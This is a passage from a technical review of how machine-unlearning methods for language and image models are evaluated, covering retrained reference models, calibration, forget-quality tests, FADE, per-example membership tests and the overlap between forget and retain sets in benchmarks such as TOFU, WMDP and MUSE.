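In the earlier example, the retrained model correctly answered 65 per cent of the questions about A's report when B's report was in the retain set, and 20 per cent when it was not. Suppose it correctly answers 80 per cent of the questions about retained texts. The table compares a perfect judge with one that misgrades 10 per cent of correct answers and 10 per cent of incorrect ones.

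| Retain set | AUROC, judge with 10 per cent errors | AUROC, perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| Without B's report | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| With B's report | 0.56 | 0.575 |

Removing every error from the judge raises the AUROC by 0.06 without the duplicate but by only 0.015 with it. If B's report contained everything the questions cover, and the model had learned it as well as any other retained text, p and q would be equal and the AUROC would be 0.5 however good the judge was.

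A judge that compares meaning might separate semantic duplicates less well than ROUGE. With paraphrases in the retain set, ROUGE still had AUROCs of 0.798 and 0.960, because the model had not learned the exact wording of the forgotten texts. A judge that ignores wording would miss this one remaining difference. The fall of the Truth Ratio to chance also suggests this, although that score is computed from probabilities rather than replies. Running a judge on the models that Lu and colleagues trained on TOFU would settle the question with little effort.

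Asking each question in many ways probably makes forgotten and retained texts even harder to tell apart. Suppose the retrained model has learned a fact only weakly from a paraphrase and answers 30 per cent of phrasings correctly. If its replies were independent, the chance of at least one correct answer in 15 attempts would be 1 − 0.7¹⁵, or 99.5 per cent. Real replies are not independent, so the rise would be smaller, but weak knowledge would still score much like strong knowledge. If the evaluator applied this test to both sets, the forgotten and retained texts would both score close to 100 per cent. Singh and colleagues use the worst case only for the forget set and average accuracy for the retain set, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

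An evaluator can instruct a judge to disregard some correct answers. In *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o count information as leakage only if nobody could infer it from the question. The rule is sensible because a retrained model gets some answers right even without added duplicates. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) notes that a model retrained without two of TOFU's invented authors still answers questions about an author's gender and birthplace correctly. But the rule covers only what the question gives away. The question about the winning goal does not give away "Silva", so the judge would count that answer as leakage, although the model learned it from B's report.

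Choosing better questions could help more than choosing a better judge. A correct answer is evidence of A's influence if it concerns a detail, such as a sending-off, that only A's report contains. To find such details, the evaluator has to search the retain set for every text that might also contain them. When B's report repeats everything in A's, no such details exist.

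## Why a score needs the retrained model beside it

Agency A may also want to know how much of its report's influence remains, since most unlearning algorithms remove only part of it. Separability does not measure this because it concerns only the order of the scores. If the company has removed 60 per cent of the influence, A needs a score that shows 40 per cent remains. Lu and colleagues suggest that such a number could help the two sides negotiate compensation when complete removal is not possible.

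### Calibration

They call this property calibration. Let k be the number of forgotten texts that still influence the model. A calibrated score, averaged over the forget set and over random choices of the k texts, satisfies

average score ∝ k ÷ |F|.

The score is zero after perfect unlearning. If half of the forgotten texts still influence the model, the score is half the original model's score.

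Lu and colleagues tested this by imitating imperfect unlearning. They split the forget set into ten parts and trained separate models on the retain set plus the first 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 per cent of the forget set. They scaled each score so that the original model gets 1, plotted it against the share x of the forget set added back, and fitted the best straight line through the origin. The quality of the fit is

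R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² ÷ Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where yᵢ is a measured score, ŷᵢ the value on the line and ȳ the mean score. An R² of 1 is a perfect fit, and 0 is no better than predicting the mean every time. An ordinary fitted line cannot do worse than the mean on the data used to fit it. A line forced through the origin can, and R² then becomes negative, with no lower limit.

Suppose the score is y = 0.95 + 0.05x, so the retrained model gets 0.95 and the original model gets 1. The best-fitting line through the origin has a slope of 1.41, so it predicts 0 for the retrained model and 1.41 for the original. Over the eleven models, the squared errors total 2.836, while the squared deviations from the mean total only 0.00275. R² is therefore 1 − 2.836 ÷ 0.00275, or about −1,030.

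Yet this score follows the share of the forget set perfectly. Subtracting the retrained model's 0.95 leaves 0.05x, for which R² is exactly 1. A large negative R² may mean only that the score starts high and rises little, as expected when the retain set contains duplicates.

### Results with and without the reference value

The score that the retrained model gets on the forget set is the reference value. Lu and colleagues computed R² for the raw scores and again after subtracting the reference value. These are the results for their arXiv abstracts:

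| Score | Reference value subtracted | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | No | 0.650 | 0.693 | −37.5 |
| ROUGE | Yes | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.923 |
| KnowMem | No | −253 | −277 | −498 |
| KnowMem | Yes | 0.006 | 0.101 | −0.331 |
| Membership inference | No | 0.677 | −14.5 | −286 |
| Membership inference | Yes | 0.990 | −0.011 | 0.273 |

None of the raw scores is well calibrated, even without duplicates. Without a reference value, the watermark metric that Lu and colleagues propose stayed above 0.96 on these abstracts. ROUGE is well calibrated in all three settings once the reference value is included, so its main problem was that its starting point was unknown.

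KnowMem has a different fault, which a reference value cannot fix. Its R² is close to zero even with the reference value and no duplicates, so it hardly responds to whether the forgotten abstracts were in the training data. It also failed to separate forgotten abstracts from retained ones.

Membership inference works with a reference value unless the retain set includes duplicates. If it does, the forget set probably already looks more like training data than the held-out abstracts do, and adding the forgotten abstracts back changes little. Lu and colleagues also drew held-out samples of different sizes for different models, which adds noise.

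The pattern on TOFU is similar. Without a reference value, the R² of ROUGE falls from −0.3 with no duplicates to −21 with semantic duplicates and −1,264 with exact ones. With the reference value, it is at least 0.991 in all three settings. The Truth Ratio improves less, with an R² of 0.995 without duplicates, 0.854 with semantic duplicates and −0.586 with exact ones when the reference value is used.

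When the retain set contained exact copies, ROUGE could not separate forgotten TOFU texts from retained ones. With a reference value, however, it tracked the share of the forget set almost perfectly, because the calibration test compares several models on the same texts. If A's texts are added back to a retain set that already contains copies, the model trains on each passage twice as often, and ROUGE evidently still rises with the extra exposure.

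The calibration test imitates imperfect unlearning by leaving some texts fully in the training data and others fully out, but a real algorithm may leave a faint trace of every text. A score that rises in proportion to the number of texts won't necessarily rise in proportion to the strength of those traces. Lu and colleagues also added the ten parts in only one order for the output-based metrics.

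### A smaller gap and more noise

With both the original and the retrained model available, an evaluator can turn a raw score into an estimate of the influence that remains:

share remaining = (unlearned − retrained) ÷ (original − retrained).

In the earlier example, the original model answered 80 per cent of the questions about A's report correctly, and the model retrained with B's report in the retain set answered 65 per cent. Suppose an unlearned model with the same retain set answers 71 per cent correctly. The share of the influence of A's report that remains is (71 − 65) ÷ (80 − 65), or 40 per cent. Someone without the retrained model's score might divide 71 by 80 and conclude that 89 per cent remained. That calculation would give 81 per cent even for the retrained model, which was never trained on A's report.

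The duplicate also makes the estimate less precise, because it shrinks the gap between the original and retrained models' scores from 60 points to 15. A 3-point error in the unlearned model's score changes the estimated share by 5 percentage points without the duplicate and by 20 with it. The evaluator would need roughly 16 times as many questions to get the same precision.

Lu and colleagues' R² values allow a rough estimate of how much the gap shrank in their experiments. If a score rises in a straight line from a for the retrained model to 1 for the original, then

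R² = 1 − 2.857 × (a ÷ (1 − a))².

For ROUGE on TOFU, which came close to a straight line, this gives a retrained model that scores about 40 per cent as high as the original without duplicates, 73 per cent with semantic duplicates and 95 per cent with exact ones. With exact duplicates, the whole range from perfect unlearning to none would be about a twentieth of the original model's score. Lu and colleagues could still measure a difference that small because they averaged ten replies to each of several hundred questions, but an auditor with a few dozen questions probably could not.

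### Forget quality

An evaluator who has a retrained model can measure how its outputs differ from those of the unlearned model, but still has to choose which outputs to compare and decide how large a difference matters. Jia and colleagues call evaluation with a retrained model "trivial" because it allows this comparison, but the methods in use make these choices very differently.

TOFU measures forget quality by comparing the Truth Ratios of the unlearned and retrained models with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Maini and colleagues chose this test because the more familiar t-test and Wilcoxon test detect shifts in the mean or median and can miss other differences between two distributions. They chose the Truth Ratio over probability because two models retrained with different random seeds can assign different probabilities to the same answer, even though both have perfectly unlearned it. In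 one check, two different base models trained on the same retain set had similar Truth Ratios on that set, with a p-value of 0.90.

A p-value does not measure how much influence remains, because it depends on the number of questions. If the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions is 0.2, the p-value is about 0.40 with the 40 questions of TOFU's smallest task, which passes. With the 400 questions of its largest task, the same gap gives about 0.0000002, which fails. Duplicates also bring the original model's Truth Ratios closer to the retrained model's, so on a small forget set the original model might pass without any unlearning. An evaluator should therefore report the original model's forget quality too.

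The result also depends on which answers the evaluator prepares. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, used gradient ascent to remove two TOFU authors from Llama 3.1-8B. Forget quality, which they report as the base-10 logarithm of the p-value, rose from −20.73 to −5.03. Yet the model still recited forgotten answers word for word, including that one author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. When they replaced the paraphrased correct answers with the original wording, forget quality fell to −31.05. (Two sets of 40 values cannot produce a result below about −22.7, so this figure must come from more data or from an error.)

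Cho and colleagues say that the rise to −5.03 implies successful unlearning, but that score corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00001, which TOFU counts as a clear failure. An improvement in forget quality can therefore mislead. Another of their results casts more doubt on the test itself. An algorithm called inverted hinge loss came close to the best possible forget quality on the largest task, but the resulting model repeated the word "the" when they asked it about an author's father's profession.

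### Comparing whole output distributions

Cho and colleagues propose a metric that needs no prepared answers, Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence (FADE). The evaluator lets each model write its own answers and checks how probable the other model finds them:

1. Put a question from the forget set to the retrained model and sample 100 answers.
2. For each answer, compute the logarithm of its probability under the retrained model minus the logarithm of its probability under the unlearned model. Average the differences.
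3. Do the same with 100 answers from the unlearned model, exchanging the two models' roles.
4. Add the absolute values of the two averages.

In symbols, with p for the retrained model and q for the unlearned one,

FADE = E[log p(x) − log q(x)] for x sampled from p + E[log q(x) − log p(x)] for x sampled from q.

FADE is zero when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. Two models retrained with different seeds also differ a little, so Cho and colleagues use the FADE between them as the lowest value an algorithm can realistically reach.

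The match example shows how a duplicate affects FADE. To keep the sum short, we count every reply other than "Silva" as a single answer. The retrained model names Silva with probability 0.65 if B's report is in the retain set and 0.20 if it is not. The table compares the retrained model with the original model and with a model trained to avoid the name.

| Model | Probability of "Silva" | FADE with B's report | FADE without B's report |
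|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.12 | 1.66 |
| Trained to avoid the name | 0.05 | 2.14 | 0.23 |

Without the duplicate, the model that avoids the name is much closer to the retrained model, but with the duplicate it is much further away than a model that has had no unlearning. In both cases, an evaluator who rewarded low scores on the forget set would prefer the model that avoids the name.

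Cho and colleagues did not test duplicates. They applied five unlearning algorithms to TOFU, and none lowered FADE to the level measured between two retrained models. Gradient ascent, with or without training on the retain set, increased it. When asked about the father's profession, the retrained models named plausible jobs such as videographer and dermatologist. The unlearned models gave these answers almost no probability and produced refusals, gibberish or a single repeated word. In image generators that had unlearned a painter's style, FADE rose with every algorithm tested. For Monet, unlearning raised it from 84 to between 172 and 335, compared with 0.27 between two retrained models. *TILDE* (2026) later used FADE for the same kind of task.

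FADE combines remaining influence and damage in one number, so a high value does not show that the forgotten text still influences the model. A model that answers every question with "the" is very far from the retrained model, but it may have lost everything it learned from the text. Only a value close to the FADE between retrained models is easy to interpret.

### Testing one text at a time

Averages over the forget set can hide a few texts that the algorithm hardly touched. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, describe a test called RULI that examines each text separately. It relies on shadow models, which the evaluator trains to learn what to expect:

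1. Train many models on varying data, so that each target text is in the training data of some models and absent from others.
2. Apply the unlearning algorithm to some of these models. For each target text, this gives models that learned and then unlearned it, models that never had it, and models that never had it but unlearned other texts.
3. Record each model's loss on the text and fit a smooth curve to the losses in each group.
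4. Take the loss of the model under examination and calculate which group it fits better.

Naderloui and colleagues use the last step for two comparisons. The efficacy comparison tests whether the loss distinguishes a model that unlearned the text from one retrained without it. The privacy comparison uses only unlearned models, and compares texts they unlearned with texts they were never trained on. In both, an accuracy of 50 per cent is no better than guessing.

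The language experiment tested RULI on GPT2-small and the even smaller Pythia-70m, which were fine-tuned and then made to unlearn seven-token sequences. With 60 shadow models, the efficacy test reached 85 to 90 per cent accuracy for both unlearning algorithms. In the privacy test, RULI identified up to 54 per cent of the unlearned sequences while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of those the model had never seen.

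The image experiments show why average scores are a poor guide. After two algorithms were applied, accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 images differed from the retrained model's by similar amounts, 7.5 and 7.75 points. But at a 1 per cent false alarm rate, RULI identified 8.5 per cent of the most strongly memorised forgotten images after the first algorithm and 22.75 per cent after the second.

Testing each forgotten text separately should help when only some of them have a retained twin. Naderloui and colleagues did not study this case. When the target is A's report, the evaluator would have to include B's report in every shadow model's training data. Otherwise, only some of the models trained without A's report would have learned the result from B, and the test would compare A's report with the wrong expectation.

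A retrained model is also useful for relearning tests, in which the evaluator briefly trains a model on the forgotten texts to see whether the knowledge returns unusually fast. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) gives the unlearned and retrained models the same amount of this training and compares how much each recovers. If the retain set holds duplicates, even a perfectly unlearned model may recover quickly. The comparison accounts for this because the retrained model was trained on the same duplicates.

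### Doubts about the reference

*Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (Khan, Laga and Sohel, 2026) warns that the retrained model is "not a gold-standard oracle" because the retain set may hold information correlated with the forget set, the model depends on one training recipe, and other models trained on the same retain set may be equally valid.

When the correlated information comes from a text like B's report, the first reason is an objection only if the goal is to remove knowledge. But duplicates can get into the retain set by accident. Khan and colleagues found only 1,175 unique questions among the 4,377 rows of MMBench, a test for models that read both images and text. A random split therefore puts about half of the forgotten questions in the retain set too, and the retrained model learns their answers.

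The other two reasons apply even when the data are clean. Cho and colleagues' three retrained models differed only in their random seed, yet one gave "a professional videographer" a probability of about 0.30 as the father's profession and another gave it less than 0.002. All three gave a fairly high probability to "a respected dermatologist in Taipei". An evaluator who used only one of them for comparison would count some of this chance variation as a fault in the unlearned model. The evaluator should therefore train several reference models and report how much they differ.

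Agreement with the retrained model also depends on what the evaluator measures, and a couple of averages are evidently much easier to match than behaviour. Khan and colleagues examined 170 unlearned models that still performed well on retained data. Compared with the original model, 78 per cent had moved closer to the retrained model in their accuracy on forgotten and retained questions, but 94 per cent had moved further from it in their internal activations. In a separate experiment with reordered answer options, the unlearned models answered 25 per cent of forgotten science questions correctly, while the retrained model answered only 6 per cent correctly.

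### Cost and stand-ins

Lu and colleagues rule out any metric that needs a retrained model, because a company that had one would not need to unlearn. Retraining a 7-billion-parameter model on TOFU took them about an hour and a half, and a company would have to retrain on vastly more data for every request. This is a strong objection to using a retrained model to check individual requests, but a much weaker one for research, where someone can retrain a small model once to find out whether an algorithm or a metric works at all.

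Many studies do not use a retrained model as a reference. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, they usually compare a new algorithm with older ones such as gradient ascent. If such a study ranks algorithms by how low they score on the forget set, and the retain set contains duplicates of forget-set examples, the top-ranked algorithm may be the one furthest from the retrained model. Yoon and colleagues accept a proxy for the retrained model if there are good reasons to think it behaves the same way.

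A small-scale experiment can provide a proxy for the retrained model's score, but its numbers may not transfer. In the pretraining experiments described earlier, the size of the retrained model had little effect on the share of deleted passages it could still complete, but the training data and the choice of passages may matter a great deal. An evaluator who estimates a reference value this way should therefore match the amount of duplication in the real retain set, which again requires searching for duplicates.

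Lu and colleagues mention another substitute from earlier work, which is to score the model on texts that resemble the forget set but were never in the training data. For A's report, these might be unpublished reports of other matches. The method fails when the forgotten text has a semantic duplicate in the retain set and the unseen texts do not. If the model correctly answers 20 per cent of the questions about the other matches, the evaluator takes 20 as the reference value, although the true value is 65. A perfectly unlearned model would then seem to keep (65 − 20) ÷ (80 − 20), or 75 per cent, of the report's influence.

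More comparable texts would reduce this error. Suppose a third agency, C, also covered matches that B reported, and the company never trained on C's reports. The model's score on C's reports would include what the model learned from B, so the score should be much closer to the true reference value. The evaluator would still have to check that B's reports overlap with C's about as much as with A's.

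## How benchmarks treat overlap, and how forgetting can damage the retained text

In most benchmarks, the forget set has little in common with the retain set, so researchers seldom encounter duplicates across the two. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks Are Weak Measures of Progress*, surveyed 72 papers from that year and found that 82 per cent tested forgetting and retention with separate sets of questions. TOFU and WMDP were the most popular sources of these questions.

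### How the standard benchmarks divide their data

Each TOFU question concerns a single invented author, who belongs either to the forget set or to the retain set. Thaker and colleagues showed that this makes the task easy. They searched every question and reply for the full name of an author in the forget set and replaced the reply with a refusal if they found one. This gave the desired response to every question in TOFU's two smaller tasks and to 99.7 per cent of the forget questions in the largest, although the model had forgotten nothing. A filter for "Silva" would work less well, because it would also block what the model learned from B's report.

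WMDP pairs its hazardous questions with retain questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects. Some of those subjects are close to the hazardous material, and the MMLU average hides the losses in them. After unlearning with RMU, the method proposed with the benchmark, overall MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.1 to 57.1 per cent. Virology accuracy fell from 52.4 to 25.9 per cent, which is about the level of guessing, and computer security accuracy fell from 65 to 45 per cent. These losses may not all be errors, since Thaker and colleagues point out that effective unlearning should lower scores on retained questions that depend on the removed data. Retraining a model without the forget set would show how large the losses should be, but WMDP has no defined forget set to leave out.

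MUSE divides its news articles at random, so reports of the same event can end up in both the forget and retain sets. In its Harry Potter half, the overlap is deliberate. The forget set contains the novels, and the retain set contains articles from the Harry Potter FanWiki, a fan-written encyclopedia that Lee and colleagues chose to represent knowledge the model should keep. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) still describes this half as a test of removing the novels' wording while keeping knowledge of their world. But when the wiki repeats a fact from the novels, KnowMem requires the model to both forget and retain it.

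The retrained model scores 28.9 on KnowMem for the novels, compared with 59.4 for the original model. On verbatim memorization, which measures how closely the model continues a passage from the novels, it scores 14.3, compared with 99.8 for the original. The wiki may not account for all of the 28.9 points, since the retrained model for the news articles also keeps about half of the original's KnowMem score without any such encyclopedia. The general model that Lee and colleagues fine-tuned had not been trained on the novels, but it may well have been trained on other pages about them. Measuring the wiki's contribution would require a third model, trained without the wiki.

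When the two sets are easy to tell apart, an algorithm can do well by recognising the type of question. Embedding-Corrupted Prompts (ECO) trains a classifier to detect forget questions and distorts them before the model processes them. On WMDP, Thaker and colleagues found that the classifier relied on an introductory phrase that the testing software added to every question. The phrase named the subject, and it included the word "college" for retain questions but not for forget questions. Without the phrase, the classifier was right 37 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance.

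### Questions that combine the two sets

Thaker and colleagues then asked TOFU questions in pairs. In one pair, the model must name an author born in Astana on a certain date (Nikolai Abilov, in the forget set) and an author born in Accra on another (Adwoa Ampomah, in the retain set). The retrained model made up an answer to the first question and answered the second correctly. A model trained to refuse forget questions refused the whole pair, while ECO let the model answer both correctly. Both methods had done well on retain questions asked alone. Gradient ascent scored about the same whether questions were paired or asked alone, but its score on questions asked alone was lower than theirs.

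In a test on WMDP, one wrong option in each MMLU question was replaced with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the unlearning data. This should not make the questions harder, and the original model's accuracy generally rose. After unlearning with RMU, accuracy over all subjects fell by about 28 points, to near chance.

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), many of them from the same group, extended these tests in *BLUR*. They joined forget and retain questions from four benchmarks: TOFU, WMDP, RWKU and Who's Harry Potter, an earlier test of forgetting the Harry Potter novels. They used the original model's answer to each retain question alone as the reference, and used ROUGE-L recall to measure how much of it the unlearned model reproduced. In the table, the first number is the score for the retain question alone, and the second is the score for the same question joined to a forget question. KL stands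 for an added term that keeps predictions on retained data close to the original model's. SCRUB raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set, using the original model as a teacher.

| Algorithm | Who's Harry Potter | WMDP | RWKU | TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.31 / 0.14 | 0.23 / 0.06 | 0.25 / 0.09 | 0.32 / 0.31 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 0.30 / 0.15 | 0.29 / 0.08 | 0.26 / 0.09 | 0.59 / 0.38 |
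| NPO | 0.30 / 0.15 | 0.19 / 0.06 | 0.19 / 0.05 | 0.52 / 0.30 |
| NPO + KL | 0.30 / 0.14 | 0.20 / 0.03 | 0.21 / 0.06 | 0.57 / 0.36 |
| SCRUB | 0.26 / 0.10 | 0.33 / 0.10 | 0.33 / 0.11 | 0.48 / 0.28 |

Every score fell, usually by half or more outside TOFU. But Hu and colleagues do not report the original model's score on the joined questions, so it is unclear how much of the fall is due to unlearning. One of their examples suggests that some of it has another cause. The original model's answer about Euler's theorem began with a prime number *p* when they asked the question alone, but with a product of distinct primes when they joined it to a question about cloning a virus. The two answers would share few words even without unlearning.

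The option swap did less damage in BLUR, where Hu and colleagues drew the replacement at random from a list of terms in the unlearning data. RMU's accuracy on MMLU fell from 61 to 50 per cent, while the other algorithms lost less than a point or gained slightly.

They also wrote 50 questions that cannot be split into two parts, such as how the Weasley twins resemble Merry and Pippin from *The Lord of the Rings*. A language model judged the answers of models that had unlearned Harry Potter. Most answers revealed nothing about Harry Potter, but more than 80 per cent scored below 3 out of 5 for correct information about the other story. The models may have answered some of these questions poorly even before unlearning. In one example, the original model wrote that the One Ring is not a physical object.

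In all these tests the overlap is in the questions, while the training texts about Abilov and Ampomah are unrelated. A model retrained without Abilov should therefore answer the Ampomah half of the pair and fail on the Abilov half. BLUR doesn't cover the case where a retained duplicate lets the retrained model answer both. For RWKU, Hu and colleagues even removed repeated and reworded questions and had GPT-4o suggest retained subjects unrelated to the 200 people in the forget set. They also assume that an unlearned model should give uninformative answers to forget questions, which is wrong for any fact that B's report contains.

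### Relearning from related text

BLUR's other test briefly trains the unlearned model on harmless text, then repeats the forget questions. Hu and colleagues prepared texts at three levels of relatedness, none of which was supposed to contain the answers. For Harry Potter, they used a passage about the character, general text about wizards and magic, and 20 paragraphs of Lorem Ipsum, a meaningless filler text. They left out TOFU because they found it hard to define degrees of relatedness for invented authors. The scores measure how much of the original model's answers to the forget questions came back.

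| Benchmark and algorithm | After unlearning | Closely related text | Text like the retain set | Lorem Ipsum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter, gradient ascent | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Harry Potter, NPO | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Harry Potter, SCRUB | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| WMDP, gradient ascent | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| WMDP, NPO | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| WMDP, SCRUB | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
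| RWKU, gradient ascent | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| RWKU, NPO | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| RWKU, SCRUB | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

Related text clearly restored more on Harry Potter and WMDP. Hu and colleagues write that relearning raised the score in every case, but training on Lorem Ipsum lowered all three RWKU scores. The RWKU results also cast doubt on what the test measures. The text resembling the RWKU retain set was about car brands, yet after NPO it restored slightly more of the answers about famous people than text about films and celebrities did. Text about car brands can hardly provide information about a celebrity's life, so the training may instead have repaired a damaged ability to write answers, which raises the number of words shared with the reference.

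Duplicates would make the test even harder to interpret, because further training on B's report would teach the model the winning scorer's name whether or not any of A's influence had survived.

### When forgetting goes too far

Suppose an algorithm trains the model to stop answering "Silva" when a user asks who scored the winning goal. An evaluator could ask the same question about B's report, which is in the retain set, so the model would lose the same points on both sets. If its score on the question falls below the retrained model's, the algorithm has removed knowledge that the model should have kept from B.

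An evaluator can distinguish four outcomes by comparing the unlearned model with the retrained one on three groups of questions. The numbers below are percentages of correct answers. The retrained model's 65 and 80 come from the earlier example, and the rest are invented.

| Model | Questions about A's report | Questions about B's report | Other retained texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 65 | 80 | 80 |
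| Correct unlearning | 66 | 79 | 80 |
| Under-forgetting | 77 | 80 | 80 |
| Over-forgetting | 10 | 25 | 79 |
| Broken model | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A metric that rewards low scores on the forget set ranks the broken model first, the over-forgetting model second and correct unlearning third. Checking the average over the retain set rules out the broken model but probably not the over-forgetting one. If texts like B's report make up 1 per cent of the retain set, the over-forgetting model averages 78.5, 1.5 points below the retrained model. The image classifier that Ye and colleagues ruined by relabelling is an example of a broken model.

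The wiki in the Harry Potter half of MUSE lets an evaluator directly check retained text related to the forget set. One of the algorithms tested, task vectors, trains a copy of the model further on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model's weights.

| Model | KnowMem, novels | KnowMem, wiki |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Retrained | 28.9 | 74.5 |
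| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO with training on the retain set | 0.0 | 22.8 |
| NPO + KL | 25.0 | 44.6 |
| Task vectors | 52.4 | 64.7 |

Gradient ascent broke the model, and task vectors left too much of the novels' content in place. NPO with training on the retain set removed too much. It scored zero on the novels, where the retrained model scores 28.9, and lost over two-thirds of the score on the wiki. NPO with the KL term scored within four points of the retrained model on the novels, so a comparison on the forget set alone would suggest nearly correct unlearning, but its score on the wiki was 40 per cent below the retrained model's.

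In the news half, which offers a rough comparison, four versions of gradient ascent and NPO with added protection for the retain set lost between 17 and 50 per cent of the retrained model's score on retained articles. In the Harry Potter half, the same four lost between 40 and 86 per cent. This fits the idea that forgetting does more harm to text related to what is forgotten. However, the two halves also use different general models, and the original model had memorised the novels much more thoroughly than the news.

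### Similar images and table rows

Three studies from 2026 measure this damage more directly, but none tests free-form text generation. Two use mainly or only images, and the third uses tables.

*Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the retain set into an adjacent part, closely related to the forget set, and a remote part. In the main experiment, a classifier sorts CIFAR-100 photographs into 20 broad groups, each containing five kinds of object. The researchers make it forget aquarium fish. The other four kinds of fish are the adjacent set, and the remaining 95 kinds of object are the remote set.

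The DELETE algorithm reduced accuracy on the forgotten training images from almost 100 per cent to 0. Accuracy remained at 98.37 per cent on remote images but fell to 3.57 per cent on the other fish. Because the other fish are only four of the 99 retained kinds, the average over the whole retain set would still be about 94.5 per cent. That average alone would not show the near-total loss of accuracy on the other fish.

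Their remedy works in two stages:

1. Raise the loss on the forget set while holding the loss on the remote set at its original level.
2. Train on the adjacent set, but remove from each update the components that would change the forget-set or remote-set loss.

The second stage needs another safeguard. An update can leave the average loss on the forget set unchanged while making some forgotten images easy again and others even harder. Cheng and colleagues therefore also limit the change in the whole distribution of losses. They sort the losses on the N forgotten images after the first stage (a₁, …, a_N) and during the second (b₁, …, b_N), and compute the Wasserstein-2 distance,

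W₂ = √((1/N) × Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²).

Without this limit, the model again classified about 19 per cent of the forgotten images correctly. With it, accuracy was 0 per cent on the forgotten images, 98.17 per cent on the adjacent ones and 98.44 per cent on the remote ones.

This is an impressive recovery, but 0 is the wrong target if the goal is to remove influence. A model retrained without aquarium fish still put 38.4 per cent of them in the fish group, because it had learned from other fish what a fish looks like. In a similar experiment with dogs among the mammals in Tiny ImageNet, the retrained model scored 62.8 per cent and the new method again scored 0. Cheng and colleagues state that they aim for the lowest possible performance on the forget set, not a match with retraining. That aim suits the removal of harmful content, but by the standard of retraining, their method over-forgets the target,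 although it protects the neighbours well.

They also ran one experiment on text, with a classifier that sorts sentences into toxic and normal. Wrong labels in its training data had led it to classify toxic sentences about LGBTQ people as normal. The task was to correct this without making it less accurate on harmless sentences about the same group. The new method reduced the share of toxic sentences classified as normal from 85.06 to 11.95 per cent, with 88.88 per cent accuracy on the harmless ones. SalUn, an older algorithm, reduced that share to 13.66 per cent but left accuracy on the harmless sentences at only 60.80 per cent.

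Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, removed 5,000 random photographs from a CIFAR-10 classifier's 40,000 training images. For each one, they found the most similar retained image of the same class, using cosine similarity between the classifier's own embeddings. They then compared the unlearned model with a retrained one on these retained images, of which 4,575 were distinct.

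The algorithm they started from resets the parts of the network that matter most for the forget set and trains those parts again on the retain set. It measures a weight's importance as the size of the weight times its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with it. The proposed remedy subtracts the weight's importance for the retain set:

score = max(importance for forget set − importance for retain set, 0).

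Accuracy on the neighbours was 0.31 points below the retrained model's with the old rule and 0.04 points below with the new one. The gap on the forgotten images also shrank, from 2.70 points to 0.56. Dividing one importance by the other instead of subtracting protected the neighbours just as well, but left accuracy on the forgotten images 3.86 points above the retrained model's, which is under-forgetting.

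The improvement on the neighbours amounts to only about 12 images. Surprisingly, the old rule had damaged the neighbours less than the retain set as a whole, where the gap was 0.49 points. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the nearest neighbours tend to be typical images with many others like them, so the model easily relearns them when it trains on the retain set. If the same holds for text, training on the retain set after forgetting might repair much of the damage to a common news story but less of the damage to a rare one with a single duplicate.

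*When Retain Constraints Conflict* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) studies unlearning in language models trained on table rows written out as text. A row typically lists a patient's age, blood pressure and glucose level, and the model predicts whether the patient has diabetes. The rows share column names and have similar values, so a forgotten row often has close neighbours in the retain set. The researchers grouped the training rows into ten clusters and chose forget sets from clusters near the rest of the data (high overlap) and from more isolated ones (low overlap). They measured success by the gap in membership inference AUC between the unlearned model and the retrained model.

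One task targets chosen columns within the forgotten rows. On data about diabetic eye disease, the AUC of a model with 3 billion parameters differed from the retrained model's by 0.27 with high overlap and 0.06 with low overlap before any unlearning. After unlearning with four existing algorithms, the gaps were 0.13 to 0.28 with high overlap and 0.07 to 0.08 with low overlap. Most of the algorithms had failed to close the original gap, so the larger gaps with high overlap do not by themselves show that overlap makes unlearning harder. On the separate diabetes data the pattern was mixed, and NPO did worse with low overlap (0.47) than with high (0.27).

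Their remedy, Conflict-Aware Unlearning, stops protecting the retained rows closest to the forget set. For a row with m numerical columns, the distance is

√((1/m) × Σ ((value − forget-set mean) ÷ forget-set standard deviation)²).

If the forgotten patients have a mean age of 50 (standard deviation 10) and a mean glucose level of 120 (standard deviation 20), a retained patient aged 60 with a glucose level of 120 is at a distance of √(1/2), or 0.71. The method drops a retained row from the protection term if its distance is below the 30th percentile of the forgotten rows' own distances. On the eye data, this reduced the gap to 0.06 with high overlap and 0.02 with low overlap.

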